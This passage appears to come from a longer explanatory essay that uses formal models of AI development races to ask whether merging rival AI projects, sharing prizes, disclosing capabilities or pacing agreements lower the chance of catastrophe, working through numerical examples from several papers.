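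A new entrant can also make the race safer if it behaves differently from the others. UChicago Harris reports that a government-sponsored project that put safety before speed could improve the overall outcome, partly because private competitors would become more cautious in response. A company that credibly committed to a slower, safer course would affect its rivals similarly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation as one of several policies that improve welfare in some environments, along with resource regulation, commitment devices and entry by a cautious public project.

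### From two teams to one

The last merger, from two teams to one, differs from the others because a sole team wins whatever it does, so the formulas behind the tables no longer apply. In the 2013 model, the sole team therefore takes full precautions, and the risk is zero for any µ. When µ is 0.1, merging five teams into two leaves at least a 90 percent chance of disaster, and merging the last two reduces it to zero.

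The model's prediction that a sole team takes zero risk is weak evidence about real projects. Rivals are the only reason to hurry in the model, which leaves out impatient investors, patients waiting for a cure and running costs, so zero risk is closer to an assumption than a finding. The same is true in Polborn's model, where a single developer has nobody to beat and gains nothing by loosening its restrictions.

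A sole team may no longer choose full safety if the 2013 model is changed so that precautions take time and success loses value as time passes. Suppose a safe success is worth 1 − cs instead of 1, where s is the team's safety level and c is the share of its value that success would lose under full precautions. The team's average payoff becomes s(1 − cs), which is highest at s = 1/(2c) if c is more than one half. If full precautions would remove three quarters of the value of success, the team chooses a safety level of 0.67 and accepts a one-in-three chance of disaster even without a competitor. If they would remove less than half, it still chooses full safety. In this version, only strong impatience undoes the benefit of a full merger.

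Other models assume that even a single team has a reason to keep developing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that earn more as their technology advances. Each firm keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good. The most advanced technology creates a risk of a disaster that would permanently end all profits, and this risk lasts until every firm has stopped.

A monopolist in this model stops development when the percentage gain in profits from going a little further no longer exceeds the added chance of disaster. If another month would permanently raise its profits by 3 percent and carried a 1 percent chance of disaster, it would continue. It therefore accepts a real risk of disaster before it stops, even though it has no rival.

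Two competing firms never stop before the monopolist would, and they may go further. Fudenberg and Koh show that there is also a limit to how far they go if each can immediately see when the other stops and both know that they are rational. They go no further than a firm would if it judged each step as though its rival's technology would stay at its current level. A full merger can then reduce the danger by at most the difference between that limit and the monopolist's stopping point.

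If a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits by the same percentage however advanced the firm's own technology is, two competitors stop at the same point as a single owner would. A merger helps much more if the firms are slow to learn of each other's decisions. A firm that stops may then wait a long time for its rival to notice and follow, so it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes.

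## What happens when merging makes rivals less hostile

In the two-team example, lowering enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 was enough to make being careful worthwhile for a team, as long as the other team was careful too. How much a merger or a weaker arrangement lowers enmity depends on why the teams minded losing.

### What enmity measures

Enmity compares the values that one team puts on three outcomes:

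e = (own success − rival's success)/(own success − disaster)

A team that values its own success at 100, a rival's at 40 and a disaster at 0 has an enmity of 0.6. If the team concludes from new evidence that a disaster would be much worse, say −100, its enmity falls to 0.3, even though it still values its rival's success at 40. A team with an enmity above 1 would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

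A team may mind losing because it forgoes profit, because it fears the winner will dominate it, or because it dislikes what the winner would do with the technology. The 2013 model combines these concerns into one number, but a contract that shares the prize affects only the concern about profit.

Suppose an enmity of 0.6 consists of 0.3 for lost profit, 0.2 for fear of domination and 0.1 for dislike of the rival's values. If two teams agree to split the profit equally, each values its own success at 0.85 instead of 1, and its rival's at 0.55 instead of 0.4. The gap halves to 0.3, which is an enmity of 0.35 when the value of a team's own success is rescaled to 1 (0.3/0.85). With a capability range of 1 and public information, the chance of disaster falls from 48 to 31 percent. To remove the remaining enmity, the teams would have to share control over the AI, which a merger can provide only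 if both sides keep a real say in the merged project.

### How much lower enmity helps

These are the chances of disaster for two teams with a capability range of 1:

| Enmity e | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

With no information, the danger disappears once e falls to 0.5, because µ then reaches en, the threshold for full precautions. Teams therefore take full precautions as long as e is no more than µ/n. With µ at 1, that limit is 0.5 for two teams and 0.2 for five. Above the limit, e and n affect the danger only through their product. Four teams with an enmity of 1 face a 75 percent chance of disaster. Halving their enmity or merging them into two teams lowers it to 50 percent, and doing both lowers it to zero.

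Lower enmity (e) helps least when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, as e approaches zero, the chance of disaster approaches 33 percent, because each team's safety level approaches its capability. A team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of about 0.6. If it chose a noticeably higher level, it could lose to a team with a capability of 0.5, which chooses a level of about 0.5. So even teams that hardly mind losing hold back on safety, because they fear that a less careful team would win. When e is exactly zero, full safety is an equilibrium, but only if the teams expect it of each other. A full merger avoids the problem because one owner sets the safety level.

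The 2013 model also gives no reward for progress, so lower enmity can't make anyone want to go faster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for that effect. In its model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, so β corresponds to enmity. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and the hazard is constant once capabilities are ahead of safety, two equally advanced firms earn more by both racing than by both advancing only as fast as safety does, provided the hazard is below half of α − β. With α at 3 percent a year and β at 2 percent, that limit is 0.5 percent a year. If β falls to 1 percent, each firm keeps more of the gain when both advance, so the limit doubles to 1 percent a year. Less hostile firms may therefore agree to accept more danger.

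### Sharing the prize by contract

A windfall clause is a promise by AI firms to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds one to the 2013 model. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Firms may not value the donation as highly as keeping the money, so the model includes a donation enmity, w, which runs from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The firms then race as if their enmity were

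e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

If firms pledge nothing, this is e. If they pledge everything, it is zero and nobody gains by cutting corners, as long as w is below 1.

Firms that don't yet know who is ahead will accept a full pledge if 1 − w is at least their expected payoff from racing. With two firms, an enmity of 0.5, a µ of 2 and public information during the race, racing has a 23 percent chance of disaster and gives each firm an expected payoff of 0.58, so they would sign if w is no more than about 0.4. Firms accept worse terms when the race is more dangerous, because they lose less by giving it up. With an enmity of 0.6 and a µ of 1, the expected payoff from racing is only 0.36, so firms would sign with a w of up to 0.64, even if they liked the donation slightly less than a rival's victory.

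Once capabilities are public, a smaller pledge can be enough. In the earlier example, the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the rival 0.5, and an enmity of 0.6 gives the leader a safety level of 0.5. If w is 0.4, a pledge of 62.5 percent halves the effective enmity to 0.3, which equals the lead, so the leader can choose full safety. The leader's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.53. A leader already far enough ahead to be fully safe would gain nothing by signing.

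The proposed clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm is bound alone. It also depends on the winner keeping its promise, and a firm with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The calculation assumes the whole prize can be divided, including any power that comes with winning. In the example where half of the enmity was unrelated to profit, even a full pledge would leave that half in place.

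In the limiting case, the partners merge with equal shares and keep the whole prize between them. With an enmity of 0.6, each of two partners gets 0.70 for certain, the average of 1 and 0.4. If they raced, each would expect 0.70 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. So teams that don't know who is ahead should always accept an equal merger if the whole prize can be shared. Once they know, a leader whose lead already allows a safety level above 0.70 would refuse equal shares, though it might accept a larger share.

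Shrinking the prize also reduces the risk in Gan's three-lab model, where the stakes are purely commercial. If the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. But even if the labs shared the prize equally, each would still ignore the danger it creates for the others.

### When states can wait and learn

Teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't wait for better safety knowledge. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies two states that can wait. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has published an abstract of the paper, but the full text is a preliminary draft.

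Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It also decides each period whether to deploy the technology and, if so, how powerful a version. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A version one level down is safer because the state understands it better. A deployment can also fail harmlessly, and then the race continues. If both states deploy, the more powerful version gets the first chance to win or to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

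Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1. These are the 2013 payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so e has the same meaning.

If two states tied at level 2 both wait for mastery, each is equally likely to get there first, so each has an expected payoff of −e/2, where e is enmity. One state could instead deploy a cautious version that has a chance p of ending the race, including a chance d of disaster. Compared with waiting, a win raises its payoff by e/2 and a disaster lowers it by 1 − e/2. Deploying is therefore better on average if pe is greater than 2d. With p at 50 percent and d at 5 percent, that means enmity above 0.2. Below 0.2, both states wait and there is no disaster, provided that bolder versions are too dangerous to be tempting.

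Stafford and colleagues find that more enmity between rivals never lowers the risk of disaster in this model, whereas most other features can raise or lower it depending on the circumstances. They suggest that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up, while Russia might.

Enmity also determines whether a state that has fallen behind is dangerous. A state at level 1 can deploy only at the limit of its knowledge, so it cannot choose a more cautious version. Assume for simplicity that it will certainly lose if it waits, and that deploying now gives it a 40 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster. Winning is better than losing by e, and disaster is worse than losing by 1 − e, so the state does better by deploying if e is above 0.2. If its chance of winning were only 5 percent, e would have to be above 0.67.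 The state gambles only if it is hostile enough and has a reasonable chance of success.

If such a laggard catches up, the danger can fall, because the laggard can now get the same performance from a version it understands better. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits while it is behind, and the danger rises when it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among human players, who chose unsafe development more often when they were behind.

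Merging the leader with a capable, hostile laggard would therefore remove a competitor that is willing to gamble. Sharing knowledge without merging is riskier, because it may encourage a laggard that had no hope of winning to try. Stafford and colleagues consider helping such a laggard catch up completely, or helping the leader get too far ahead to be caught, but suggest that reducing enmity may work better than either.

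### When rivals spend safety gains on speed

Making a technology safer can also make states more willing to deploy it. Economists call this risk compensation. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, one state starts a level ahead, each has a one-in-four chance of gaining a level in each period, and a cautious deployment causes a disaster 5 percent of the time. Working through the model with these settings gives the following overall risks:

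| Disaster risk of the most powerful version | Overall risk if e = 0.3 | Overall risk if e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |

At the lower enmity, a 25 percent risk deters both states. Neither deploys while one is behind, and both deploy the cautious version if they draw level. When safety research lowers the risk to 15 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the overall danger quadruples. At the higher enmity, both states already did this at 25 percent, so the research only makes them safer. Friendlier rivals never face more danger than hostile ones in this model, but they are more cautious to begin with, so safety research can reduce their caution more.

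The same thing could happen when rivals pool safety research. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a case where everyone shares a breakthrough and companies then deploy systems just as risky as before. Felstead recommends joint safety research to avoid a race to the bottom, but while the labs remain rivals, they may use some of the benefit to move faster.

In Gan's model, the loss is smaller. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same speed. But they respond by raising the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. The other model may exaggerate the reversal because its states jump between a few versions of a technology,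 while Gan's labs adjust their speed gradually.

Risk compensation may continue after a merger. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a sole developer would wait for mastery because waiting has no downside. But in Gan's model, even labs under a common rule speed up when safety research improves, though their risk still falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent. If a merged project also values earlier results, it too may use part of a safety gain to finish sooner.

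### Whether the members have to trust each other

Armstrong and colleagues write that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs". One objection is that joining a project doesn't make its members friends. Governments that distrust each other would still do so within a joint project, and divisions of one company can compete for its resources.

Enmity in the model is a difference between payoffs, so two partners who detest each other have an enmity of zero if each does equally well whichever of them succeeds. Payoffs can also give rivals a reason to cooperate without merging. *The IAEA Solution* describes a self-enforcing pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

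Separate firms need some trust if each must decide when to stop. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model trust as a firm's belief that its rival is rational rather than a type that will never stop. They find that when trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A single owner with real control over both projects doesn't have to guess whether a rival will stop, because it can stop them both.

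A merger lowers enmity only if the members believe they will receive their shares and keep their say in decisions once the project succeeds. If they expect whoever controls the finished system to take everything, a contract that promises otherwise will not make them less hostile.

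## What better information about rivals' capabilities does

Teams that merge have to show each other how far along they are, if only to agree on their shares. According to the abstract of "Racing to the Precipice", the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and about their own, which would be a reason to hesitate. The paper's formulas support only part of that claim, and in later models the effect depends on how the race works.

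### The three cases compared

For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Capability range µ | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The first row fits the abstract. Most of the increase comes from teams learning their own capability. At these values, a team that doesn't know its capability takes full precautions, because it expects to win half the time and carelessness would make those wins too dangerous. A team that knows its capability chooses a safety level of half that capability, so a weak team takes few precautions. Learning the rival's capability as well adds another nine points.

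In the second row, learning the rival's capability makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge such cases in the body of the paper. Having no information is never less safe than having private or public information, but public information can be safer than private information when both µ and enmity are low. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than private up to a µ of about 1.67, but at an enmity of 1 it is never safer.

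The paper therefore suggests encouraging teams to share more when µ and e are both low, and to keep their knowledge secret when either is higher. It adds that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Developers that already test and sell their systems can't go back to not knowing their own capability, so in practice they can only choose whether to keep that information private or make it public.

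### Why disclosure calms some races and worsens others

The averages conceal two opposite effects. These are the chances of disaster for two particular pairs of teams, with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | 40% | 0% |

The teams in the first row are both strong. While each knows only its own capability, it expects to win and takes nearly full precautions. Once they learn that they are almost level, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, and both drop most of their precautions. In the second row, the stronger team skips some precautions because its rival might be close behind. When it learns that the rival is far behind, it can take full precautions without losing the race.

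Safety is x/(e + 1) when information is private and ∆/e when it is public, so disclosure makes the race safer when the weaker team has less than 1/(e + 1) of the stronger team's capability. This threshold is half at an enmity of 1 and two thirds at an enmity of 0.5. As long as µ is no more than e + 1, the same fraction is also the share of all pairs that disclosure helps.

With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, disclosure makes as many pairs safer as it makes less safe, yet the average risk rises because safety can't exceed 1. A lead of 1.5 makes the leader no safer than a lead of 1, so pairs far apart in capability gain less safety from disclosure than closely matched pairs lose.

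This limit matters more as µ grows. With private information, the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak, so doubling a large µ cuts the risk to about a quarter of its previous level. Doubling µ only halves the risk with public information, because the winner then takes risks whenever the teams are close. At an enmity of 0.5, raising µ from 5 to 10 lowers the risk from 3.0 to 0.8 percent with private information, and from 9.7 to 4.9 percent with public information.

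### When a small lead doesn't decide the race

Closely matched developers are so dangerous in the 2013 model because the slightest lead wins. In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, luck also affects who wins, but it matters less as the decisiveness m increases.

Take two teams that know they are exactly level. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth es more than losing, so the expected gain is mεes/4. The team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/2. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

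s = 2/(me)

with a ceiling of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, level teams choose a safety level of 0.22 if m is 10 and 0.44 if m is 5. They take full precautions once m falls to about 2.2. In the 2013 model m is infinite, so their safety is zero. Even a modest amount of luck therefore removes the worst consequence of finding out that a rival is level.

Luck makes less difference when capabilities are private. A team then never learns that its rival is equally capable, and the typical winner is far enough ahead that a small fall in decisiveness (m) hardly changes its chances. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that as decisiveness falls, safety improves faster when capabilities are public than when they are private.

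In the main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, private information is more dangerous when m is below 6, and public information is more dangerous when m is above 6. Disclosure creates an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for harm from spreading true information, only when m is above 6. Having no information is at least as safe as having private information at any m. In this example, the formula for the no-information case gives a risk of 1 percent when m is 5 and 11 percent when m is 10.

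The example also suggests that the information hazard can be small. At these values, the risk is 49 percent whether information is private or public, even when m is infinite. The nine-point gap in the first table comes from a wider capability range and slightly higher enmity.

At a decisiveness of 6, a team with a lead of 0.1 points wins 65 percent of the time, so luck still matters a lot. But a team that dropped all its precautions would beat an equally capable, fully careful rival 99.8 percent of the time. Disclosure therefore does no harm on average at this level of decisiveness, even though extreme recklessness nearly guarantees a win against such a rival.

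Nobody has measured decisiveness (m) for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. By that reasoning, AI development is more decisive if progress comes mainly from enlarging known systems than if it depends on a new idea. Decisiveness can also rise during a race, as it did for the atomic bomb, so disclosure that helps early on may do harm near the end.

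In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI labs regularly published capability results while investing heavily in safety research. They see this as evidence against the 2013 model and attribute the labs' behavior to uncertainty about which research would succeed. Concern for reputation or low enmity could also explain it. The researchers also warn against relying too strongly on any single model, including their own.

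If losing teams can also cause disasters, the race becomes more dangerous in all three information cases. Weak teams gain some reason to take more care, because their safety matters even if they lose, but this does not make up for the general loss of caution. Reassuring the leader is then not enough to make the race safe, because the team behind it may still be running dangerous tests.

### Evidence from the Cold War

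Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of disclosure with races between the United States and the Soviet Union. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Honest disclosure of such a large gap might have prevented the rush.

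The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in October 1957, had the opposite effect. It showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he now reversed that decision, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear programme hidden and assembled six weapons without setting off a race.

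These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they are weak evidence for the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and the missile race only partly fits. In the model, a country that learns it is far ahead should relax. The United States learned this in 1961, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. Khrushchev's boast also shows that a claim about capability doesn't inform the other side until they can check it.

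### When firms can see a rival change speed

In the models so far, teams choose once, so they can use information only to learn where a rival stands. If development continues over time, information is more useful because teams can also learn whether the rival has slowed down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* studies this second use. Its background is a September 2026 proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to "pace the frontier" by slowing AI development until safety research and institutions catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

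In this model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Whenever that firm is above it, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. As before, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

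The paper compares two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level with each other advance exactly as fast as the safety threshold once they have reached it. If they are moderately above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it develops at full speed to catch up, while the leader may race a little further before waiting. Pacing firms also race if safety is so far behind that waiting for it is not worthwhile.

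Suppose α is 60 percent a year, β is 40 percent and g is one half. These rates are invented, and the hazard takes a single constant value whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. The model then has three regions:

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| 10% to 30% a year | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
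| Above 30% a year | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

The lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β). If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows 10 percentage points a year faster, but both face the hazard. When the hazard is below this limit, each firm earns more if both race than if both pace. Either firm can secure at least that much by racing alone, so an agreement to pace breaks down.

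The upper limit, (1 − g)α, applies to a leader at the safety threshold whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing down, the leader gives up 30 percentage points of profit growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Above this limit, the leader does better by slowing down even against a racing rival, so endless racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

When the hazard lies strictly between the limits, both firms would do better if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In the paper's example, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the rising hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9. A leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.345 by racing immediately and 0.340 by slowing until the rival catches up, so it races.

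### What happens when progress stays hidden for a while

An agreement to limit the pace of AI development works only if a firm that speeds up provokes a response. Developers may use a model internally long before they release it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about such models, partly because companies protect trade secrets.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Until a model is deployed, the rival can't see it, and it brings neither profit nor danger. With a lag of one year and g at one half, a firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains half a year of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but both firms now move at the same speed, so it can't close the gap. At the rates above, that lead makes the cheating firm's profit 22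 percent higher than it would be if the rival were level. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive.

Adding a discount rate of 30 percent a year to the invented rates gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 12% | 6 months |
| 15% | 15 months |
| 20% | 2.9 years |
| 30% or more | Pacing survives at any lag |

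The lag matters most when the hazard is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. At a very high hazard, a firm has reason to pace even if its rival would never detect its cheating. The paper suggests that firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that assesses advanced AI models. The paper assumes that a hidden model harms nobody, which probably understates the case for revealing progress, because a dangerous system might cause damage inside a company before release.

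Faster news that a rival has stopped doesn't always help firms that distrust each other. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational rather than a type that never stops. Assume the model's rates are annual. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 years on average to arrive, rational firms can stop immediately and together in equilibrium. If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than about 7 months, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to plan never to stop.

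The middle range is so dangerous because a firm loses little by racing on until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Neither firm wants to stop without that proof. When the news arrives faster still, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly, so stopping first becomes worthwhile. The example assumes extreme distrust and a technology so dangerous that a race would last about a year on average before disaster, but it still gives a reason to doubt that a small improvement in monitoring necessarily helps.

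### Inside a merged project and after a break-up

Members of a fully merged project learn each other's capabilities, but they no longer compete, so the information hazard does not apply. A shared owner also sees internal progress as it happens, although it might still choose to advance capabilities faster than safety.

A merger that breaks up can leave the race more or less dangerous than if it had never happened, because the former partners now know each other's capabilities. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, their chance of disaster after the break-up is 42 percent on average, compared with 33 percent if they had never merged and each had known only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk after a break-up is also 42 percent, but it would have been 56 percent without the merger.

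A break-up that increases enmity could erase the benefit in the second case. If µ is 1 and enmity rises from 0.5 to more than about 0.74, the race after the break-up is more dangerous than the original one. At an enmity of 1, the risk is 67 percent.

These averages assume that the partners' capabilities are still independent draws, but partners that have worked together may have become more alike. For the pair with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster was zero once each team knew the other's capability. If the weaker team leaves the merger with a capability of 1.1, the risk is 90 percent. Becoming more alike does less damage in a less decisive race. When m is 5 and enmity is 1, the risk is 60 percent even if the partners separate with equal capabilities.

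When a merger ends, the former partners remember how capable the other was, which starts a race between close rivals. But they can no longer see each other's new work, so they can't tell whether the other has slowed down. The same problem arises if merger talks fail after the teams have compared results. An independent evaluator could reduce this risk by examining both teams during the talks and disclosing the comparison only if they merge. A merger agreement could also provide for continued inspection after a break-up.

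### What outsiders can see

A merger also changes what outsiders know about the merged project and what the project knows about them. In the 2013 model, showing an outsider the project's capability helps if the project is far enough ahead. For this to hold, the outsider must have less than half the project's capability at an enmity of 1, and less than two thirds at an enmity of 0.5. A merger that widens the leader's advantage can make disclosure safer. If the merger brings two weaker teams level with the leader, disclosure can start a race that secrecy would have avoided or delayed.

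A merged project may or may not be easier for outsiders to observe than several separate ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that secret models used only internally are harder to monitor than models released to customers. The monitoring options it lists include spies, whistleblowers, cyber espionage and interviews by international authorities. If two companies that sell their models merged into a secret state project, outsiders would lose the evidence they now get from product releases. In the invented example, with a hazard of 15 percent a year, pacing with an outsider would become impossible if the lag increased from 12 to 24 months.

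Spying could limit that increase. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that the Chinese government would find out about a secret American project, citing the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. It also predicts that rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not a developer announces its progress, in which case secrecy would do little to calm them.

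A single project might keep secrets better, but Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* describes the effect on security as unclear. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more resources to protect them with, but it might have just as many security components, and it might provoke larger attacks sooner.

A merged project could also choose to be open, within limits. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a trade-off in arms control: inspectors need to see enough to confirm compliance, but a state may prefer an arms race to inspections that expose its military secrets. The paper rates the prospects for controls on superintelligence as fairly good, because developers could keep the computers that train it separate from those that run military AI. A merged project that separated these computers from the start would have less to hide from inspectors.

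The merged project also needs to know how far along outsiders are. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed that project's lack of caution largely on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". The paper argues that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress in the past, and advises a centralised project to put significant intelligence resources into assessing it. An accurate estimate would make the merged project more careful if it showed a large lead, but could make it less careful if it showed that the outsider was nearly level, especially late in a decisive race.

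## How much of the hurry comes from competition

A merger can remove only the part of the hurry that comes from having rivals. Gan's November 2026 model gives the most detailed estimate of that part. It splits a lab's reasons for speed into impatience, the hazard externality and the contest for the prize. In its main example, competition accounts for nearly all of the danger, but the example uses several assumed numbers and leaves out the extra compute a merged project would have.

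### How delay buys safety

The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each lab divides its compute among serving customers, safety research and capability research. The safety share is fixed at 5 percent, and each lab chooses one capability share for the whole period.

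A lab's speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute it spends on capability research, so a quarter of the compute gives half the speed. Slowing down delays a lab less than this suggests, because every lab's compute doubles every six months and a slower lab reaches the later stages with more chips. A lab that cuts the share of its compute spent on this research from 50 to 25 percent lengthens its takeoff period only from 18 to 22 months.

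Delay gives developers more time to learn about safety, and a year of safety research at the usual share cuts every later hazard by 64 percent. But delay also means more months spent operating dangerous systems, so without safety learning it would make a catastrophe more likely. In Gan's baseline the extra knowledge matters more than the extra exposure, partly because three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability range, which a lab at full speed crosses in about three months.

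Gan measures the total danger over time as cumulative hazard, H. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so an H of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. For labs that spend half their compute on capability research, V is 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month, because the extra knowledge lowers H by about 0.108 and the longer exposure raises it by about 0.026. If every lab took a month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. In the baseline, V shrinks as labs slow down, because less danger is left to remove.

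### When a racing lab stops speeding up

Suppose one of three equally advanced labs speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. Its project accounts for a third of the danger all three share, so H rises by V/3 and the lab's expected payoff falls by a fraction of about V/3.

The lab also gains in two ways. It gets its reward a month earlier, which is worth 0.25 percent because Gan discounts future income at 3 percent a year. The month's lead also raises its chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to 35 percent. The prize is half of the industry's value, or 1.5 times what each lab expects to receive, so the better odds add 2.5 percent to the lab's payoff. Together the gains come to 2.75 percent, so the lab keeps speeding up until V/3 reaches that level, which happens when V is 8.25 percent.

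For n labs, the gain and the loss are equal when

V/n = r + κ(n − 1)π/n, which gives V = nr + κ(n − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (Polborn uses π for something else), and κ is Gan's measure of decisiveness. When κ is 0.075, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08.

Under a common rule, all labs speed up or slow down together, so none improves its odds against the others. The rule also accounts for the danger at every lab, so the labs stop speeding up at the point where V = r. In the example, labs under this rule accept another month of delay if it lowers H by at least 0.25 percentage points, whereas racing labs accept it only if H falls by at least 33 times as much.

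The 8.25 percent has three parts:

| Reason to hurry | Formula | Three labs |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | r | 0.25% a month |
| Hazard externality | (n − 1)r | 0.50% a month |
| Contest for the prize | κ(n − 1)π | 7.50% a month |

### How much risk each part explains

These are the results for three labs. Gan reports all of them except the 37 months, which follow from the same equations.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
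|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the second row, each lab counts all the danger its own research creates but still competes for the prize. In the third row, a lottery awards the prize, so speed doesn't help a lab win it, but each lab still ignores the danger it creates for the others.

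A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which achieves 91 percent of that reduction. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Either force alone produces a fairly slow race, and labs reach a research share of 50 percent only when both are present.

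A full merger removes both forces at once, so the order matters more for arrangements short of a merger. In this example, a contract that shared the prize equally would bring most of the benefit of a common rule. A liability rule that charged each lab for the danger it imposed on the others would leave a 33 percent risk, because the labs would still compete for the prize.

### Which numbers are assumptions

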